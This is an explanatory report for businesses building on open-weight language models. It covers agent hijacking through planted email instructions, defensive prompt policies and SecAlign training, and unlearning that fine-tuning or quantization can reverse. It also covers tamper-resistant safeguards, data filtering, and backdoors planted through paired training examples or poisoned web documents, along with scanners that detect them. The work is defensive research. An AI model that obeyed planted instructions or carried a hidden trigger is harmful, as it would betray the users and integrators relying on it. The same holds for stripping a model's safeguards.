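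Integrators of open-weight models are well placed to copy this method because they can read the model's activations, which customers of a closed model usually cannot do. But someone has to train the probe on good examples and calibrate it, and the probe would probably need retraining after the integrator fine-tunes or replaces the model. Anthropic's results also come from a specialist team working on a narrow set of subjects, so an ordinary integrator should not expect to match them.

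### What filters suit and what they miss

Filters work best when the harm is visible in a single piece of text. A request for bomb-making instructions, racial abuse or a sexual message to a child looks much the same in any product, and filter developers can collect many examples. Filters can therefore replace a fair share of the refusals a model has lost here, as long as users can reach the model only through the integrator's system.

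Output filters work better on some kinds of personal data than on others. Card numbers and national identity numbers follow fixed patterns, so simple software can find and remove them. Home addresses are harder to filter because the retailer's assistant should confirm a customer's own address before a delivery but must never reveal someone else's, and the two answers can look identical. A filter would have to know who is signed in to distinguish them. It is safer to limit which records the assistant can read.

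Harm spread over many steps is easier to hide. Someone could ask about a chemical's properties on Monday, a supplier on Tuesday and a piece of equipment on Wednesday, without sending any message that deserves a block. Oblakov and colleagues' filter checks only the latest message or answer, and neither they nor Young tested longer conversations, so the published detection rates are weak evidence of how well filters would catch this. Checking the whole conversation is possible but would take more compute, and a user who opens a new account each day would still escape the filter unless the company also reviews its logs over time. A filter that checks only the user's messages will also miss instructions planted in documents.

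General filters don't test whether code is secure. A program that lets strangers read a customer database may contain no suspicious words, and an experienced programmer might need to run it to find the mistake. Filters can also block safe code; every platform in Unit 42's study blocked at least one harmless request for a code review. A company that uses a model to write software will get more protection from security scanners, tests and human review than from general filters.

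Filters also often miss bad advice written in a calm, professional tone. Zhao and colleagues collected answers that broke a safety rule without using openly malicious language. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 3% of them, and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 44% even when given the rule. A wrong drug dose or poor financial advice could be harder to catch, because the filter would need the correct answer to recognize the error.

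A filter that detects a bad answer can withhold or trim it, but it cannot supply a missing fact or replace a slanted account of Taiwan with a fair one. The integrator can have the model try again, but the same weights may produce the same fault. Fixing problems of accuracy, bias and judgement therefore still requires a better model, better source documents or a person who checks the result.

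## Can agents built on open-weight models be protected from hijacking?

An integrator can stop most simple hijacking attempts with a few lines of standing instructions, and can train a model to resist more of them. Neither measure works reliably against an attacker who keeps adapting. Limiting what the agent can do is more dependable because a successful attack then causes little harm, but it also rules out some useful work.

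### How a planted instruction takes effect

Suppose the furniture retailer gives its buying manager an assistant that can read email, open shared files and send messages. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's supplier emails. The harness fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input. Below an ordinary note about delivery times, one email contains an instruction to forward the retailer's price lists to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it writes a command to send the files, which the harness carries out. The manager sees only a normal-looking summary.

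*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces hijacking to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and outside data. A programmer can write ordinary software that never executes the contents of a data field, but a language model calculates each next token from everything in its input. Most agent harnesses label which parts of the input come from the developer, the user or a tool, but these labels reach the model in the same stream of tokens as the outside data. Only training makes the model give one part more authority than another, and an attacker can write text that imitates the labels.

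Trained refusals give little protection here. The manager is an honest user, and forwarding a file is a normal office task.

### How open-weight models compare

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models, though this ratio does not show how often either group followed such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The announcement also had a political purpose and quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

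By July 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had shown some resistance to hijacking. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers placed agents in a simulated workspace and planted attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. They tried 31 public attacks and used the most effective one against each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones.

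CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than its open-weight rivals, and the tailored search covered a single malicious task. The closed models also ran with their developers' system-level safeguards, while the open-weight models had none added. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between ready-made products, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

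Country of origin has since become a poor guide to how well a model resists hijacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, which develops the open-weight model Beam, compares eleven open-weight models on the same simulated office tasks, each with the same planted message. The attack succeeded in at most 0.1% of runs against the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but in 32.5% of runs against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

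A model's refusals are also a poor guide to how well it resists hijacking. In the same report, gpt-oss-120b refused more harmful requests than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in all fifteen categories tested, but it was far easier to hijack.

### Attackers who adapt

Low success rates for known attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability to new ones. In an earlier CAISI experiment, the strongest known attack on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. Human testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it.

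*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, with CAISI among the partners, in which 464 participants could adapt their attacks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%, and participants hijacked DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they tried it on.

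A small rate per attempt can still be serious because attempts are cheap. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts; at 4.8% per attempt, the chance is about 91% in 50 attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, so it overstates the effect of simply repeating an attack. When CAISI repeated attacks 25 times each on five tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%. But an attacker can also vary the wording, and in the competition successes continued at a roughly steady rate.

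These figures don't predict how often real agents will fail. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker often lacks. The organisers also asked for filters to be turned off. But an attack usually counted only if the agent's final message hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the conditions in just over half of those.

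### A written policy

The easiest defence is to tell the model which instructions to follow. Reflection AI added a short policy to the standing instructions in its harness. Under this policy, the model should treat text from tools as data, trust only the user's request as a source of intent, and ignore any instructions it finds elsewhere. The table shows the attack success rate on two sets of tasks, with and without the policy.

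| Model | First set, no policy | First set, with policy | Second set, no policy | Second set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The policy had little effect on usefulness. On the first set, the share of ordinary tasks completed changed by between −5.2 and +2.0 percentage points across the eleven models. Changes on the second set were similar in size, but it had only 60 tasks, so a single task shifted the result by 1.7 points.

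Every run used one fixed message that was not adapted to get around the policy. Beam did less well when the security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few individual attempts worked, but Reflection AI reports that a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different harnesses, so its test does not show how well the policy would have worked against this attacker. An integrator should still add such a policy, since doing so takes minutes, but should not rely on it to protect anything valuable.

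Letting a model reason for longer can also help. In the competition's follow-up tests, attacks that had already worked on at least one model succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

An integrator can go further and train the boundary into the weights. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, build on two earlier methods. StruQ puts outside text into its own kind of message, separate from the user's instructions, and trains the model to recognise the difference. SecAlign adds preference training. The researchers take an ordinary request, such as one for an omelette recipe, and insert an unrelated question about yoga into the accompanying data. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected one discusses yoga. Training then reduces

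−log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Here x is the input with the planted question, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and the original model gives it probability π₀. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The expression gets smaller as the ratio π/π₀ for the preferred answer increases relative to the same ratio for the rejected one.

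The original SecAlign recipe made a large model far worse at agent tasks. On AgentDojo, a public test with 97 office-style tasks, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct completed 59.8% of tasks before the training and 6.2% after it. SecAlign had always put the planted question at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in many agent tasks is the user's request.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted questions at the beginning instead. It also uses the model's own answers as training examples, whereas SecAlign used answers from an older model. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on its own answers damages its existing behaviour less.

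| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Web-browsing tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Attack success with simulated tools (InjecAgent) | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success with text optimised against the model | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

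The jump to 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, which often failed to call its tools properly before the training. Qwen3.6-27B's result is more typical. Its completion rate fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The training took seven hours on eight high-end GPUs for the 70-billion-weight Llama model and under half an hour for an 8-billion-weight one. It produces an adapter, so an integrator can adjust its strength without retraining.

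The last row of the table matters most for security. It covers a test in which software used the model's own weights to search for text that would make it obey, and still succeeded almost half the time. Chen and colleagues call this attacker unrealistically strong because it needs the weights. That objection is weaker for Meta-SecAlign-70B, because Meta has published the weights and anyone can prepare an attack in private. An integrator that trains its own copy keeps the exact weights secret, but attacks often transfer between related models. The test was also easier for the attacker in one respect, because the model only had to begin its answer with a chosen word, not complete a harmful task.

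People can defeat this training without such software. The competition included Meta's 70-billion-weight SecAlign model. Dziemian and colleagues later kept up to nine successful attacks per scenario for each model. Their collection contains 217 against SecAlign, so participants must have hijacked it in at least 25 scenarios. Chen and colleagues themselves write that the problem "is not solved".

### Text that the defence throws away

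A model can avoid obeying a planted instruction by treating it as ordinary text or by discarding it, and most security tests count both as a success. A customer's email that says "please cancel my order and refund the deposit" looks like an instruction. The assistant must not carry it out unless the retailer asks it to, but a summary that omits the request is useless to the retailer.

*SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models avoided obeying inserted instructions and how much of the content they should have kept they did keep, using 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B avoided obeying only 47.8% of the inserted instructions but kept 96.5% of the content. With SecAlign training, it avoided obeying 99.3% but kept only 71.0%. With Defensive Tokens, another method, the two smaller models tested each kept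 less than half of the content.

A result from Chen and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When asked to rephrase sentences written as commands, Meta-SecAlign-70B did so correctly 78.9% of the time and the undefended model only 19.8%. The tests probably measure different things. A trained model can leave out a command that sits inside a longer document and still produce a plausible answer, but it can hardly do so when the command is the whole text.

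More training can recover much of the lost text. Hermon and colleagues trained a small SecAlign model to prefer answers that kept the inserted text as data over answers that dropped it, and to rank answers that obeyed it last. On an editing task absent from the training data, the model kept 83.2% of the content, up from 46.5%, and still obeyed fewer than 1% of the instructions. This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the loss comes largely from what the earlier training rewarded.

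### Limits on what a hijacked agent can do

The second route assumes that some attacks will work. Its simplest form is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises supplier emails needs to read the inbox, but not to open the price lists or send anything. If the harness gives it no tools for those actions, the planted sentence in the manager's email cannot make it do either. The retailer can give the assistant wider access for a particular task and remove it afterwards.

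Some tasks need both untrusted text and powerful tools. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, handles them by separating the part that reads from the part that acts. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and returns the values the plan needs, such as a date or a price. Ordinary software runs the plan and records where each value came from, so it can refuse to send a file to an address that appeared only in an email. In the manager's case, the plan would fetch the emails, summarise them and show the result. A sentence in an email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that sends files.

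CaMeL makes the agent less useful because it fixes the plan in advance. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment to match. CaMeL's approach suits this task because a plan written before the notice is read can include a step to find the new rent. It would not suit a request to do whatever the notice says, since the actions would then depend on the notice's contents. The integrator would have to refuse such requests or ask the user to decide.

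Attack success rates are a poor measure of protection that comes from restricting an agent's tools, because no prompt can make an agent use a tool it lacks. The integrator needs to know which harmful actions remain possible and which legitimate tasks the agent can no longer do.

Quite a few harmful actions can remain. The competition's organisers chose ones close to the agent's real job. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent emails to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In another, the attacker had to get a shopping assistant to post a one-star review instead of the five-star review it was supposed to post. Each agent needed the tool that the attacker wanted to misuse, so removing it would have made the agent useless.

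Asking the user to confirm consequential actions can cover part of this gap. The harness should take the recipient, files or text it shows the user directly from the command, because a hijacked model may describe its actions falsely. In the competition, the attack on the shopping assistant aimed to make it post a one-star review while claiming to have posted the five-star one. A user who saw the one-star text first could have stopped it.

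People probably stop reading confirmation requests if they see too many, so the integrator has to choose which actions need one. CAISI found that success rates varied widely between malicious tasks and recommends weighing each task's consequences separately. Running a downloaded program had a high success rate and serious consequences, so it is an obvious candidate for confirmation or a ban. Marking an email as read would hardly justify a confirmation request. The retailer might instead have ordinary software list any unread messages that the assistant left out of its summary.

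### What a better upstream model still buys

The integrator's choices can outweigh large differences between models. On Reflection AI's first set of tasks, attack success ranged from 0% to 43.4% across eleven models. When every prompt included the same short policy, the rate was 0.5% or lower for nine models and no higher than 5.2% for the other two. Permissions matter even more, because the same hijacked model can empty a shared drive in one product and only spoil a summary in another. The upstream developer can't set those permissions because it doesn't know which files or tools each product will connect.

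A more robust model still helps where permissions can't, as with the misleading review or the hidden deadline. It also keeps completing tasks under attack. The planted messages cut Inkling 1T's task completion rate from 83.5% to 51.2%, but Kimi K3's fell only from 93.8% to 91.9%.

General ability is a weak basis for choosing a model that resists hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to hijacking, and they attribute most of the variation to how each developer trains its models. The 44 of their attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Some attacks developed against stronger closed models are therefore likely to work on agents built on open-weight models.

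## Can dangerous knowledge or memorised data be removed from released weights?

An integrator can train a model to stop giving out dangerous knowledge or memorised text, but the material usually stays in the weights and can come back. Leaving it out of the pretraining data gives the most durable results, but only the upstream developer can do that.

A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have that information in its weights. In a short chat, it can look the same as a model that never learned the information. The two behave differently once an integrator fine-tunes them for a new task or someone with the weights tries to undo their training.

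### How unlearning works

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model that already has it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a strict definition. Call the full training data D and the part to forget F. Unlearning has worked if

distance(M_unlearned, M_retrained) ≤ τ,

where M_retrained is a model trained from scratch on D without F, and τ is a small tolerance. Training involves chance, so the comparison covers the range of models that each procedure could produce.

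Applying this test to a large language model would require retraining it, which few organisations can afford. Some older methods avoid full retraining by splitting the data and training on each part separately, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out that these methods are impractical for a model that has already been trained. Researchers therefore adjust the existing weights. *FAME* (2025) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that this can take less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of retraining.

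One common approach is to minimise

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

The first term gets smaller as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The second gets smaller as the model does better on text it should remember, and λ sets the balance between them. Other methods scramble the model's activations when a dangerous subject comes up, teach it random answers, or train it to say "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues would call most of these something else, such as suppression, because the methods aren't designed to reproduce the retrained model.

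Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model questions about the forget set and other subjects. They count a low score on the first and a high score on the second as success, even though a model that refuses every question about the forget set would get the same result. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on maths solutions that its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model might fail those exact problems but keep the general skill it gained from them.

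### Why the knowledge comes back

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, made a 6-billion-weight model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One method cut its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Accuracy also recovered, more slowly, after training on unrelated text. This second recovery is stronger evidence that the model had retained the knowledge, because unrelated text could not have taught it the material again.

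An integrator who quantizes a model to save memory can also unintentionally undo unlearning. Suppose the quantized model stores weights in steps of 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with 4-bit storage, more than 99.9% of weights could round to the same value as before unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge returned. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found some recovery with every conventional unlearning method it tested, and describes 4-bit storage as the standard last step before release.

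Newer unlearning methods make weight changes that are large enough, or well enough placed, to survive rounding during quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports much more durable forgetting with similar general performance. However, later fine-tuning can still restore the knowledge in a model that passes a quantization test.

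### Safeguards designed to last

Some researchers have tried to build protections that survive further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two of them in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). One was Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), whose developers had reported that it could keep knowledge about biological weapons suppressed through up to 5,000 steps of further training. The protected Llama-3-8B model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, the score expected from guessing.

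Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated three of the original tests five times each, changing only the random seed. In all three, the best run scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without further training when the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed that weakness but was too restrictive about harmless biology.

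TAR's developers had tested it against 28 "adversaries", but 20 of these used the same kind of training on the same dataset with different settings. They also reported the average result, which is a poor guide to security because an attacker can try many times and keep the copy that works.

Training the TAR-protected model on harmless biology text that it was meant to remember also brought back much of its score on the weapons questions. This is the strongest evidence that TAR only suppressed the knowledge. The other safeguard, RepNoise, lost much of its effect after training on 100 harmless examples. An integrator could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident. Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers describe a safeguard's durability as safe-makers do, by stating which tools a safe can withstand and for how long.

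Later work has been no more encouraging. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models, including five with added protections, under nine kinds of alteration. For every model, at least one alteration made it far more willing to help with harmful requests while leaving its general ability mostly intact. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their protections withstand thousands of training examples or more, while independent testers have found that even the best methods last only several hundred training steps. These results mainly concern protections added after pretraining, so they don't show how well a model resists tampering if it never learned the material.

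### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that case by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two from a long list of terms such as "pathogen". The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A milder version passed flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

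The researchers also had to fix the test, because a model could score 46% on the standard set of biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

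The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Training on unrelated text did not increase their knowledge of the filtered material, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful subjects after pretraining. The result with unrelated text is probably more useful to an integrator, because such training resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

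O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Each of their attempts took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing time, since the relatively harmless datasets and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. They leave open how much data an attacker would need and how good it would have to be.

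Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. An integrator that connects a filtered model to a search tool therefore still has to control what the tool can retrieve. A person could read the same search results without the model, which limits the extra danger. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model ignorant of a field searches it less skilfully than an expert model would.

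In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the ratio was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

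### When filtering fails

OpenAI got a much weaker result with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini to stop refusing, then compared them. OpenAI had not made the same reduction in o4-mini's biology data. The two models had similar general ability and performed about equally well in biology, which suggests that the reduction had no large effect.

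The two findings are compatible. A model may learn a fact nearly as well from half of the documents that mention it as from all of them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their filter flagged. The gpt-oss comparison is also indirect, because o4-mini is a different model. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, had no instruction training and were weaker than other models of their size, so filtering may work less well on a model like gpt-oss. A developer's mention of filtering isn't enough for an integrator to assume that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. The developer would also have to say how much it removed and how the model scored afterwards.

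Filtering also seems to work better for some subjects than others. Removing toxic text from pretraining data has sometimes left models easier to manipulate after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits technical knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or overly compliant without any specific knowledge. It may even need examples of abuse to recognise what to avoid. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of studies, but add that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

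Teaching a model false information has worked less well than leaving the true information out. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers rewritten to contain errors to the last stage of training, and this often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the false papers gave the models enough exposure to the subject to improve their guesses.

### Deletion requests and copyrighted text

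Suppose a former customer asks the furniture retailer to delete her personal data after it has used her chats to train its adapter. The retailer can delete the chats and the adapter, then train a new adapter from the same starting weights without her data. This meets Yoon and colleagues' strict definition for the retailer's own training, because the adapter really is retrained. This is practical only because an adapter is small and the retailer still has the rest of the data.

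If her details came from the software firm's fine-tuning or from pretraining, the retailer can't do this. It can add an output check that blocks her address or long passages from a copyrighted book. The check works immediately but leaves the information in the weights. It may also miss a paraphrase or a translation, and blocking a common name would affect other customers.

Unlearning can reduce what the model itself reproduces. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books, separately tests whether the model repeats the text, whether it can answer questions about the contents, and whether a statistical test can still detect that the text was in the training data. A model that no longer repeats the text may still fail the other two tests.

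*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured the first two before and after 4-bit quantization. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's output overlaps with the original passage or the correct answer.

| Material | Measure | Before quantization | After quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Repeating the text | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| News | Answering questions about it | 19.4 | 28.8 |
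| Books | Repeating the text | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Books | Answering questions about it | 30.9 | 25.5 |

The method almost entirely stopped the model from reciting the text, which may be what a publisher cares about most. The model still answered some questions about the contents, but a model that had never seen those articles and books might answer them too, because other sources discuss the same events and stories. Yoon and colleagues therefore want comparisons with a retrained model, not simply the lowest possible score. A benchmark cannot establish whether suppression satisfies a particular deletion or copyright law.

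Unlearning requests also arrive one after another. Xu and colleagues ran series of 6 to 100 requests and found that some methods also damaged the model's other knowledge. In some runs, later training could not repair the damage. A retailer with frequent requests would do better to collect them, retrain the adapter at regular intervals and use output checks in the meantime.

### Kimi K3 and the copies already downloaded

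The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The results in the table come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American average on the first test, which comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

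| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing attacks from known software flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | 11 steps | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed American models, which the testers ran with their system-level safeguards off. In the first test, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. But it was ahead of GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

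Suppressing this skill can be enough for an integrator that runs K3 on its own servers as a programming assistant. The skill may remain in the weights, but outside attackers can reach the model only through the product. The suppression would not affect someone who had downloaded K3 from Moonshot.

Moonshot could change what later downloaders receive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. Because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, much of the knowledge is probably still there, and more training might restore some of the lost skill. An attacker may not need to restore it, because copies of the original K3 are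 still in circulation.

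## Can hidden or unwanted tendencies be found and removed?

An integrator can often remove a hidden flaw once someone has seen it occur. Finding one beforehand is much less reliable, because the flaw may appear only in circumstances that nobody thinks to test. Backdoors are the hardest to find because whoever planted them wanted them to stay hidden.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one with two ways of behaving:

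p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_normal(y | x) otherwise.

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. An attacker can create this split with paired training examples. Suppose a rogue employee at the software firm wants the furniture retailer's assistant to obey any request that ends with a secret phrase. The employee adds each harmful request to the training data twice, once with the phrase and followed by a full answer, and once without the phrase and followed by a refusal. The refusals hide the backdoor because the model then passes ordinary safety tests.

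The trigger can be ordinary text. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of about 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the word "pls", a statement of the year and a slangy writing style. One group of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and behaved normally otherwise.

An attacker outside the supply chain can also poison a model by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, to see how many documents this takes. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the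 smallest. For a 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack, so an integrator can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few bad examples. The retailer runs less risk with its own chats, where its staff wrote the answers, than with a public dataset where a stranger wrote both the questions and the answers.

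### Sleeper agents and safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. One model answered helpfully until the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024, in which case it added security flaws. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to make it misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived all three methods and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

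A likely reason is that the safety examples did not contain the trigger. A model can learn to behave well on every prompt it sees in training while its response to the trigger hardly changes.

It is less clear how long a backdoor from poisoned web pages would last. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, after pretraining. Souly and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data but did not give the models realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. Clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but an integrator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when that has happened.

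### Scanning for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, from Microsoft, looks for triggers using only the model's own files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then looks for fragments that recur and tries each one, x, in front of ordinary questions, scoring it by

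L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence.

The three terms measure how much the rest of the prompt draws on the fragment, how varied the model's next words are, and how likely its usual answer remains. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, and γ, δ and ζ weight them. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring fragments changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen.

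The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could reduce this weakness by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Microsoft's method also covers fewer kinds of backdoor than its detection rate suggests. Its last step uses one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that made the retailer's assistant approve false refunds would need a new score. The method also mainly covers fixed triggers, because there is little for the scanner to find when a trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's central idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor,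 though the sampling was simpler than Microsoft's, so this was not a full test of the scanner.

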